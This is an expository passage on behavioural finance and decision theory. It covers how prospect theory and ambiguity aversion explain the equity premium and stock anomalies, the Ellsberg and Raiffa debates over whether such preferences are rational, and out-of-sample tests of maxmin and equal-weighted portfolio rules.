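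Loss aversion isn't known precisely either. If λ is 1.3, as the smaller meta-analysis suggests, an investor would be indifferent to the earlier stock fund if she judged her returns about every two months. The even split between stocks and bonds is a somewhat better check, because Benartzi and Thaler didn't choose the period to produce it. But they chose the period to make all stocks and all bonds equally attractive, and a mixture is then likely to be preferred because the two don't always fall together. People who know little about investing also tend to divide their money evenly between whatever funds they are offered.

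Benartzi and Thaler also tried to use the one-year period to explain the high returns on small companies' shares. A single small stock scored about the same as a portfolio of large ones, so the returns make sense if people judge small stocks one by one and large ones as a group. People may do this, but the explanation adds an assumption to fit one more fact, and Benartzi and Thaler called the result preliminary.

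### When past gains soften losses

A fixed degree of loss aversion can explain why stocks have high average returns, but not why their prices swing much more than dividends do or why high prices tend to come before poor returns. In *Prospect Theory and Asset Prices*, Barberis, Huang and Santos (2001) addressed all three facts by letting loss aversion depend on how an investor's holdings have performed. The investor in their model cares directly about changes in her financial wealth, as well as about consumption. A new loss hurts her less after gains, because it only eats into what she has won, and more than usual after earlier losses.

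Suppose stocks pay a dividend of $4 that grows by 2% a year, and investors require a return of 6%. The price is 4/(0.06 − 0.02) = $100. If good news raises the dividend by 5%, to $4.20, the price should also rise by 5%. But if the gain also makes investors less afraid, and they now accept a return of 5.5%, the price rises to 4.20/(0.055 − 0.02) = $120. The price has risen by 20%, four times the percentage rise in the dividend, and investors can expect a lower return from then on.

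The model also fits the weak link between stock returns and consumption, because its investors dislike losses even when they can keep up their spending. It so explains more facts than Benartzi and Thaler's calculation, but it has more adjustable parameters, including how strongly earlier losses add to the pain of new ones.

Its central assumption, that people become more cautious after a loss, is also hard to square with the usual account of the disposition effect. In that account, the curved value function makes people take more risk after a loss, and so keep their losing stocks. Both could be true if people treat losses on a single stock differently from losses on all their wealth. If so, a model has to specify which kind of loss an investor is thinking about, and prices don't show which it is.

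### Scoring stocks by their past returns

Comparing thousands of stocks provides many more chances to refute prospect theory than a single equity premium does. In *Prospect Theory and Stock Returns*, Barberis, Mukherjee and Wang (2016) proposed that people judge a stock by treating its past returns as the possible outcomes of a gamble. If enough investors do this, they will pay too much for stocks whose past returns look attractive under prospect theory, and those stocks will then earn low returns.

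Two invented stocks show how this works. Over the past 60 months, one returned nothing in 59 months and 60% in the other. The second returned about 2% in 59 months and lost 60% in the other. Both averaged 1% a month. With prospect theory's 1992 parameters, the first scores +2.7 and the second −2.9. Investors who judge stocks this way would bid up the first and neglect the second, so the second should earn more afterwards.

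Barberis and colleagues calculated such a score each month from every stock's previous five years of returns. Stocks with high scores did later earn less, both in the United States and in most of the foreign markets they examined. Jackson (2017), in a summary for the CFA Institute, notes that the US data run from 1926 to 2010 and that high average returns, low volatility and positive skewness all raise a stock's score. In a 2014 draft, Barberis, Mukherjee and Wang report that the effect was strongest among small companies, where less sophisticated investors probably have more influence on prices.

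This is better evidence than the calibration of the equity premium, because the parameters came from the 1992 experiment and the prediction could have been wrong. But investors who followed expected utility would also overpay for stocks with good histories if they believed that a stock's past is a good guide to its future.

### How many anomalies does it explain?

Finance researchers call a pattern in average returns an anomaly if the standard measures of risk don't account for it. Barberis, Jin and Wang (2021), in *Prospect Theory and Stock Market Anomalies*, tested a model with all the parts of prospect theory on 23 anomalies. For each group of stocks, they measured volatility, skewness, and how much the stocks' holders had gained or lost. They used the model to predict the group's average return from these measurements, then compared the prediction with the actual average.

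The prospect theory model helped to explain more than half of the 23 anomalies. Barberis, Jin and Wang (2019) reported in an earlier draft, which covered 22, that the model did particularly well with momentum, volatility, financial distress and profitability, and poorly with the value anomaly. Momentum is the tendency of recent winners to keep winning. Investors who hold these stocks have gained, so they are on the part of the value function where people avoid risk, and they will keep the stock only if it offers a high return. Shares in companies near bankruptcy earn low average returns, which fits a taste for long shots.

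Value stocks are cheap relative to measures such as the company's assets. Their prices have often fallen, leaving their holders with losses. Under prospect theory, investors with losses seek risk, so they should accept low returns. But value stocks have historically earned high returns, so the theory clearly fails to explain one of the best-known patterns in the data.

The count is hard to interpret. Random guesses about whether each return was too high or too low would be right about half the time, and many anomalies overlap, so the 23 patterns amount to fewer than 23 independent tests. But the model also predicts the size of each return, and it uses one set of preferences for all of them, which makes it harder to adjust after the fact.

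Investors who sell winners too readily can affect prices, whatever their reason for selling. Their selling holds a rising stock below its value for a while, and the price then drifts up. Mazzucchelli and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of such effects. Yang and Yang found that changes in the disposition effect predict stock returns beyond what standard models do, and Cui and colleagues found that the effect helps forecast market volatility. Both findings would hold equally well if slow learning caused the disposition effect.

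### An ambiguity premium

Ambiguity aversion could also explain a high equity premium. In the maxmin model, an investor with logarithmic utility holds (m − k)/σ² of her wealth in stocks, where m is the average premium, σ is the standard deviation, and k is how far below m the premium falls in her worst case. She holds exactly all her wealth in stocks when m equals σ² + k. With the historical standard deviation of 16.7%, σ² is 2.8 points. If k is the sampling error of about 3.5 points, m must be 6.3 points, which is almost exactly the historical premium.

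But her consumption would then have to swing as much as stocks do. Based on actual US consumption, the reward for risk is only about half a point when A is 2, and k would have to be 5.7 points. Epstein and Schneider point out that an ambiguity premium can be large even when stocks hardly move with consumption, which is the main attraction of this explanation. But it has the same weakness as the yearly review, because economists can also choose k to fit the premium. To test the idea, economists need to measure ambiguity separately and see whether returns follow it.

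In 2009, Evan Anderson, Eric Ghysels and Jennifer Juergens worked out what each professional forecaster's predictions implied for the stock market, and treated wide disagreement as a sign that the odds were unclear. Excess returns on stocks were higher when forecasters disagreed more. This link was stronger than the link between returns and volatility, the usual measure of risk.

Disagreement is not quite the same as ambiguity. Five forecasters who are each certain of a different premium disagree a great deal but face no ambiguity. If all five instead give a best guess of 5% and think the premium could be anything from −5% to 15%, they agree completely but face a lot of ambiguity. Disagreement can also lower returns, because when pessimists can't easily sell short, optimists push the price too high. In 2002 Karl Diether, Christopher Malloy and Anna Scherbina found that the companies with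 the most disagreement among analysts about their earnings had lower returns afterwards.

Menachem Brenner and Yehuda Izhakian (2018) measured ambiguity from prices alone. They used price movements within each trading day to estimate how likely different returns were on that day, then measured how much those probabilities changed from day to day within a month. If the chance of a large fall is 10% every day in one month and alternates between 2% and 18% in another, the average chance is the same, but the second month counts as more ambiguous.

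Investors seemed to demand a higher return for ambiguity when gains were likely and to accept a lower one when losses were likely, so there was no single premium. Laboratory subjects show the same pattern, which makes the result more believable. But the probabilities could also change from day to day for reasons everyone understands, such as a scheduled interest rate decision. Volatility would then shift without anyone being unsure of the odds.

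There is some evidence that markets reward investors for bearing ambiguity, but the size and even the sign of this premium depend on how one measures it. Stock sales by ambiguity-averse Americans during the financial crisis may help explain why prices fall when doubt rises, but they don't show how large the premium is.

### Why prices can't separate preferences from beliefs

A price depends on both how likely investors think an outcome is and how much they care about it, and only the combination is visible. Suppose a security pays $100 if the market crashes this year, the safe interest rate is zero, and the security costs $4. At least four kinds of stockholder would pay that price as insurance:

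| Investor | Chance of a crash she has in mind | Why she pays $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, expected utility | 2% | An extra dollar is worth twice as much to her after a crash |
| Risk-neutral, expected utility | 4% | It is the average payoff |
| Maxmin | Between 1% and 4% | She plans for the worst prior |
| Prospect theory | 1% | She gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of 4% |

More data on the same price would not show whether investors are risk-averse or are risk-neutral and expect more crashes. Knowing how often crashes happen would help only if we assume that investors know it too. Otherwise, even if crashes are rare, the price could reflect risk-neutral investors who were too pessimistic. Trading records have the same problem, because a person may sell a stock that has risen either because she enjoys the gain or because she thinks the stock will fall.

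Surveys can help distinguish changes in investors' loss aversion from changes in their expectations. In the model of Barberis, Huang and Santos, people know that stocks will return less after prices have risen, but buy them anyway because they are less afraid of losses. In 2014, Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer compared several surveys and found that investors instead said they expected higher returns than usual after prices had risen. Survey answers may not reflect the views of the people who move prices, but they suggest that some of what looks like changing loss aversion is really changing optimism.

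## Whether an investor should follow either theory

A theory can describe how people invest without being good advice, since a common choice may still be a mistake. To judge advice, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed that a choice is rational for someone if she would not regret it after seeing an analysis of her decision that gave her no new facts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, adopt this test even though they criticize ambiguity models. Savage's axioms don't pass it easily, because Savage himself violated them in Ellsberg's urn problem and kept his choices after reconsidering.

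### Ellsberg's case for caution

Ellsberg imagined a cautious person arguing with a defender of Savage's axioms. The defender complains that she counts the bad possibilities twice, since her best estimate of the odds already allows for them. She replies that she would act on that estimate if they were betting pennies, but she knows she has little evidence for it. When the stakes are important, she also wants to know how much she might reasonably expect to lose. Her rule leads her to choose acts whose expected value changes little if her estimates are wrong, and she gives up only a little expected value if they are right.

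An investor with logarithmic utility might estimate the equity premium at 5% but think it could be anywhere from 2% to 8%. She puts 125% of her wealth into stock if she trusts her estimate, and 50% if she plans for a premium of 2%. The table shows the guaranteed yearly return on her wealth that she would value as much as each holding, for three values of the true premium.

| True premium | 125% in stock | 50% in stock |
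|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.6% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 8% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

The smaller holding varies much less in value. Compared with the larger holding, it earns her 1.1 points a year less if her best estimate is right, 3.4 points less if the premium is 8%, and 1.1 points more if the premium is only 2%. If she thought 2% and 8% equally likely, the larger holding would therefore be better on average. So Ellsberg's defence works only for someone who doubts that she can say how likely a 2% premium is.

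Ellsberg saw no obvious reason why the cautious rule should lead to worse results in the long run, but he did not find the argument for it uniquely compelling. He also accepted that its bias towards familiar choices would make it more appealing to some people and less credible to others.

### Raiffa's coin

Raiffa objected that tossing a coin to pick a colour turns the unknown urn into a fair bet. Some respondents had preferred a known urn with only 49 red balls, and they could have raised their chance of winning from 49% to 50% by choosing the unknown urn and tossing a coin. But Ellsberg had not offered them that option, and he noted that a coin might have changed their choices. Raiffa's point is good advice for anyone who can choose her colour, but it does not show that those respondents chose wrongly.

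Raiffa also applied a coin to the three-colour urn, where most people prefer bet I (red) to bet II (black), and bet IV (black or yellow) to bet III (red or yellow). Suppose option A gives them bet I on heads and bet IV on tails, while option B gives bet II on heads and bet III on tails. Both options offer an even chance of $100 whatever the colour of the ball. If it is black, for instance, A wins on tails and B wins on heads. Yet people with these preferences should apparently prefer A, because it gives them the bet they like better however the coin lands.

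In his 1962 thesis, Ellsberg replied that the coin either changed the problem or left people with no compelling reason to prefer A. The maxmin model supports this reply. Bet II wins only if the ball is black and bet III only if it isn't, so an even chance of each gives a one-half chance of winning however many black balls there are. Before the toss, a maxmin bettor is indifferent between A and B. But if she holds option B and the coin lands on heads, she is left with bet II and would rather have bet I, so her preferences change even though she has learned nothing about the urn.

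Raiffa's trick is of little use to an investor. If she bought stock on heads and sold it short on tails, her average premium would be zero whatever the true premium was, and she would still bear the risk, so she would do better to hold no stock.

### Broken plans and refused information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that ambiguity-averse people face worse problems when they learn something between two decisions. Their main examples use the three-colour urn. Suppose a risk-neutral maxmin bettor will win $100 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't yellow, she will learn this and can then bet $100 on red or black.

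Planning to bet on black amounts to bet IV, which has a known two-thirds chance of winning and is worth $67 to her. Planning to bet on red amounts to bet III, which could have as little as a one-third chance and is worth $33 to her, so she plans to bet on black. Then she hears that the ball isn't yellow. It must be one of the 30 red balls or one of the black ones, of which there are between zero and 60. The chance of black is now between zero and two thirds, and the chance of red is between one third and one. Red has the better worst case, so she switches to red and ends up with bet III.

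This can cost her money for nothing. If she could have had bet III for free but paid $20 for the chance to carry out her plan, she ends up with bet III minus $20, which leaves her worse off whatever the colour of the ball.

If she foresees that she will switch, she has a reason to avoid the news, because committing to black without hearing it gets her a bet worth $67 instead of $33. She would therefore pay up to $33 not to learn a relevant fact. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think this should embarrass her, as refusing to look at the data should embarrass a statistician.

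She could instead resolve to keep to her plan whatever she learns, but then money she has already spent can affect her choices. Suppose she has to pay a fee to win on yellow, and can bet on red or black for free if the ball isn't yellow. If the fee is $30, she pays it, because bet IV is worth $37 to her after the fee, against $33 for a bet on red alone. If the ball isn't yellow, she then bets on black. If the fee is $40, she doesn't pay it, and she bets on red. She faces the same final choice with the same information in both cases, and only her past spending differs.

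Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people avoid the unknown urn because they misapply a habit that is sensible outside the laboratory, where anyone who offers a bet may know more about the odds or be able to change them. That possibility is a good reason for an investor to distrust a stranger who recommends an obscure share, but a much weaker reason to avoid a cheap fund that holds the whole market.

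### What the replies give up

Siniscalchi answers in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these results come from a trade-off that anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices must face. An expected-utility investor judges each decision only by what can still happen, and she carries out her plans. Having both habits is equivalent to following the sure-thing principle and the usual rule for updating probabilities, so someone who breaks that principle must give up at least part of one of the two habits.

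Siniscalchi accepts that people may not want to carry out their original plans. In his approach, the investor foresees how her preferences will change and chooses the best plan that she will follow. Information still has a positive value to her, but hearing it can take away her ability to commit herself, and she refuses it when that loss outweighs the information's value. Siniscalchi agrees with the critics that it is irrational to fail to foresee the change and end up worse off in every case.

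Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated this kind of defence. They argue that a smoker who throws away her cigarettes can't reason away her craving, but a bettor can change how she thinks about odds. Siniscalchi replies that if a bettor has thought it over and still has the same preferences, critics who call them irrational are only expressing their own taste. That seems right about consistency, but her preferences still leave her worse off by her own standards, because whenever she can't avoid the news she ends up with a bet that she valued at half as much.

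Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff instead have people stick to their plans, and give up the rule that a decision should be judged only by what can still happen. In their approach, the bettor who paid $30 discards the priors that give black less than a one-sixth chance, because they would make her change her mind, while the bettor who didn't pay keeps them. So two people with the same evidence and the same original priors can end up with different beliefs because they made different plans.

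Epstein and Schneider's recursive model preserves both habits by restricting the set of priors. The investor forms one range of probabilities for the next piece of news and another for what follows it, and she must consider every combination of the two. In the urn example, the chance that the ball isn't yellow is between one third and one, and the chance that such a ball is red is also between one third and one. Combining them puts the chance of red between one ninth and one, although she knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. At worst, bet IV then never wins, while bet III wins with probability one third, so she prefers III to IV and no longer makes Ellsberg's choices. She can keep her plans only by ignoring the known share of red balls.

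This restriction is less troubling for stocks, because nobody knows the overall odds in advance and returns arrive one after another. But it still rules out some reasonable beliefs. For example, an investor who thinks the premium is a fixed number between 2% and 8% must also allow for a premium of 8% this year and 2% the next.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, conclude that rational beliefs need justification as well as the consistency that the axioms require. They ask whether all cydophines are abordites, two words they made up. Someone who follows Savage must act as if she had a probability for this. Any number would be consistent with the axioms, but she has no reason to choose one over another. The axioms also permit someone to start out certain that smoking is harmless and never change her mind, whatever the evidence.

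They don't claim that maxmin is perfectly rational either, because it breaks the sure-thing principle, which they also find compelling. When there is too little evidence to justify a probability, they suggest either keeping to a default or planning for the worst. They say that in some situations no choice is perfectly rational, though some are more rational than others. On this view, no single rule settles every case, and the right rule depends on how much the investor knows. Her estimate of the premium on US stocks rests on more than a century of returns, so it is far from arbitrary, but an estimate for a new cryptocurrency might be little better than a guess.

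Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, takes the related view that a good choice should hold up if one's estimates are wrong, which doesn't always mean avoiding ambiguity. Nehring agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing models fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational, and accepts that robust choices will sometimes be inconsistent with one another. This view is close to Ellsberg's original defence, and it seems the best reason for an investor to be cautious about an estimate she doesn't trust.

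### Which parts of prospect theory survive reflection

Kahneman and Tversky never recommended prospect theory. They wrote in 1979 that it leads to unacceptable results, such as choosing an option that is worse in every case, and that people normally correct such choices when they notice them. The theory describes what people do when they don't notice. In 1986 they argued that no theory could both describe people's choices accurately and be good advice. For example, people accept that the wording of a problem shouldn't matter, but it still affects their choices.

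Choices that depend on wording clearly fail the test of reflection. In the problem that illustrated narrow framing, people stopped choosing the worse pair of options once they saw the combined results. A financial adviser could exploit the same weakness by comparing a fund's return with zero for one client and with a higher target for another. Neither client would have a good reason to let the choice of comparison decide how much of the fund to hold.

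Distorting known probabilities is also hard to defend. With the 1992 parameters, someone would pay up to $1.56 for a 1% chance of $100. If she bought 1,000 such tickets with independent draws, she would spend $1,560, win back $1,000 on average, and have about a 95% chance of losing money. She might enjoy hoping for the prize, but she should decide what that enjoyment is worth to her instead of treating a 1% chance as larger than it is.

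Some theorists doubt that departures from expected utility are mistakes when the odds are known. Allais thought it reasonable to pay extra for certainty. After reading his work, Ellsberg wrote in his thesis that he was no longer sure Savage's axioms were right even when the probabilities were known. So an investor may be able to defend a special preference for certainty, provided it doesn't depend on how the options are described.

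Loss aversion is the easiest to defend as a legitimate preference. Expected utility theory has no rule about what people should care about. If a loss would make an investor miserable, that misery is a possible consequence of buying stocks, and she isn't making a mistake if she gives up some money to avoid it.

She could still overestimate how miserable she would be. In experiments that Deborah Kermer and colleagues reported in 2006, people expected losses to affect them more than equal gains, but then felt less bad about losing than they had predicted. The stakes were small, so this may not apply to someone who loses half her savings. She may also be worrying about a loss on one holding that she would not mind if she considered all her wealth together, as with the investor whose house was a larger risk than her stocks.

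An adviser can help an investor who dislikes losses by working out how much it costs her to avoid them. On the figures used earlier, someone with $100,000 and ordinary risk aversion of A = 5 gives up the equivalent of a sure $625 a year by owning no stocks. If she knows this, considers her wealth as a whole and still prefers to avoid the worry of owning stocks, it is hard to identify a mistake in her choice.

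### How wide should the range be?

An investor who wants to protect herself against a bad estimate has to decide how bad it could be. Suppose she has 50 years of returns with an average premium of 5% and a standard deviation of 20%. If yearly returns are independent, the standard error of the average is

20%/√50 = 2.8 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.5% to 10.5%, so fifty years of data don't rule out a stock premium of zero. She would need about 62 years with the same average for the whole interval to be above zero.

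An expected-utility investor also allows for this error, but it hardly changes her holding. If she has no other information about the premium, the error adds 0.0008 to a yearly variance of 0.04, which lowers her holding from 125% of her wealth to about 123%. The holding of a maxmin investor with logarithmic utility depends mostly on which interval she uses.

| Interval | Worst premium | Chance of confusing it with 5% | Share of wealth in stock |
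|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | – | 125% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 37% | 77% |
| 68% (one standard error) | 2.2% | 31% | 54% |
| 80% | 1.4% | 26% | 34% |
| 90% | 0.3% | 21% | 9% |
| 95% | −0.5% | 16% | 0% |

So the same data can support anything from borrowing to buy stocks to owning none. Scientists often use 95% intervals to avoid announcing effects that don't exist. An investor has no particular reason to adopt that convention, because staying out of the market is also costly if the premium is real.

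The third column follows a method that Epstein and Schneider describe for choosing the range. The investor compares her best estimate with an alternative and asks how often she would pick the wrong one from 50 years of data. If the true premium were either 5% or 2.2%, and she picked whichever was closer to the average in her data, she would be wrong 31% of the time. She then plans only for alternatives with an error rate at or above a limit she sets. With a limit of 30%, she holds about 51% of her wealth in stock, and with a limit of 10%, she holds none. The limit is easier to interpret than a confidence level, but she still has to choose it.

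Epstein and Schneider also suggest a learning method, in which the investor starts with a wide set of priors and narrows it as data arrive. She then doesn't need to pick one best estimate, which is useful when the economy has recently changed and old data may mislead her. The answer depends on how wide a set she starts with and how quickly she discards priors. The detection method suits a situation in which learning has slowed but the truth is still unclear.

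A statistical method can help the investor be consistent, so that she doesn't use a 95% interval for foreign stocks and a 50% interval for her employer's, but it can't determine how cautious she should be. It also covers only the error that comes from having a limited number of returns. If she studies US stocks because they have done unusually well, the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

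### Testing portfolio rules on new data

A researcher can judge a rule by how it would have performed on data the investor had not yet seen. She estimates average returns and risks from, say, the previous ten years, uses the rule to choose a portfolio, and records its return over the next month. She then moves the ten-year window forward by a month and repeats the process. A rule that favors assets whose high past returns were due to luck will do well in the estimation period and badly afterwards.

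Lorenzo Garlappi, Raman Uppal and Tan Wang tested the maxmin approach in this way in 2007. Their investor puts a confidence interval around each estimated average return, or a joint one around several of them, and plans for the worst values within it. If she uses one joint interval for all the averages and invests only in risky assets, her best portfolio mixes the one that would be best if the estimates were right with the one that has the lowest possible variance, which doesn't depend on the estimated averages. The less she trusts the estimates, the more weight she puts on the low-variance portfolio.

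Garlappi and his co-authors found that these portfolios changed less over time than those from standard and Bayesian methods and had higher Sharpe ratios on the new data. The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns.

In 2009, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared 14 portfolio models with the simple rule of putting an equal amount into each asset. Across seven datasets, no model was consistently better than equal weighting. With portfolios of US industry sectors, the standard optimal portfolio would have had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 if the investor had known the average returns and risks for the whole period in advance. When the investor had to estimate them from past data, the ratio fell to 0.08, compared with 0.19 for equal weighting.

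They also calculated that, with returns like those of US stocks, the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weighting with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Equal weighting gives up any benefit from knowing which assets are better, but it avoids large bets on assets that were merely lucky.

Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in 2010 that the estimates were at fault. Estimates based on a few years of returns can imply that stocks will lose money on average, which no sensible investor would expect. When they used longer histories or simple, plausible assumptions about returns, optimised portfolios usually beat equal weighting. This criticism is fair, and it also weakens the case for maxmin, because an investor who can improve a poor estimate with common sense may not need to plan for the worst.

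### What better past performance can justify

These tests give good evidence that investors should not act on noisy estimates as if they were exact. They don't show that an investor should have maxmin preferences. The investor who plans for a premium one standard error below the 5% estimate puts 54% of her wealth into stock. So does an expected-utility investor who is sure that the premium is 2.2%, or one who trusts the 5% estimate and has a risk aversion of A = 2.3. All three earn the same returns, so we can't tell from their returns which of them reasoned best.

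An investor also can't use the Sharpe ratio to decide how much stock to own. If she can borrow at the safe rate, putting 54% or 125% of her wealth into the same fund gives the same ratio. Equal weighting doesn't help either, because the share in stocks then depends on which funds are available. Someone whose pension plan offers nine bond funds and one stock fund would put 10% into stocks, and if the plan added another stock fund, that would rise to 18%.

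Differences between rules are also hard to measure. Suppose one rule truly earns one point a year more than another, and the yearly gap between them has a standard deviation of ten points. After 30 years, the standard error of the average gap is 1.8 points, which is larger than the advantage. A one-point gap would take nearly 400 years to become statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Researchers who try many rules on the same few decades of data will also find some that did well by chance.

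Even a large gap may be weak evidence about a rule that protects against rare disasters. US stocks did so much better than Treasury bills after 1926 that an investor who stayed out of stocks for fear of a bad premium did very poorly. That is a reason to doubt such fears about US stocks, but it doesn't prove they were unreasonable in 1926, just as a homeowner whose house never burned down wasn't necessarily wrong to insure it.
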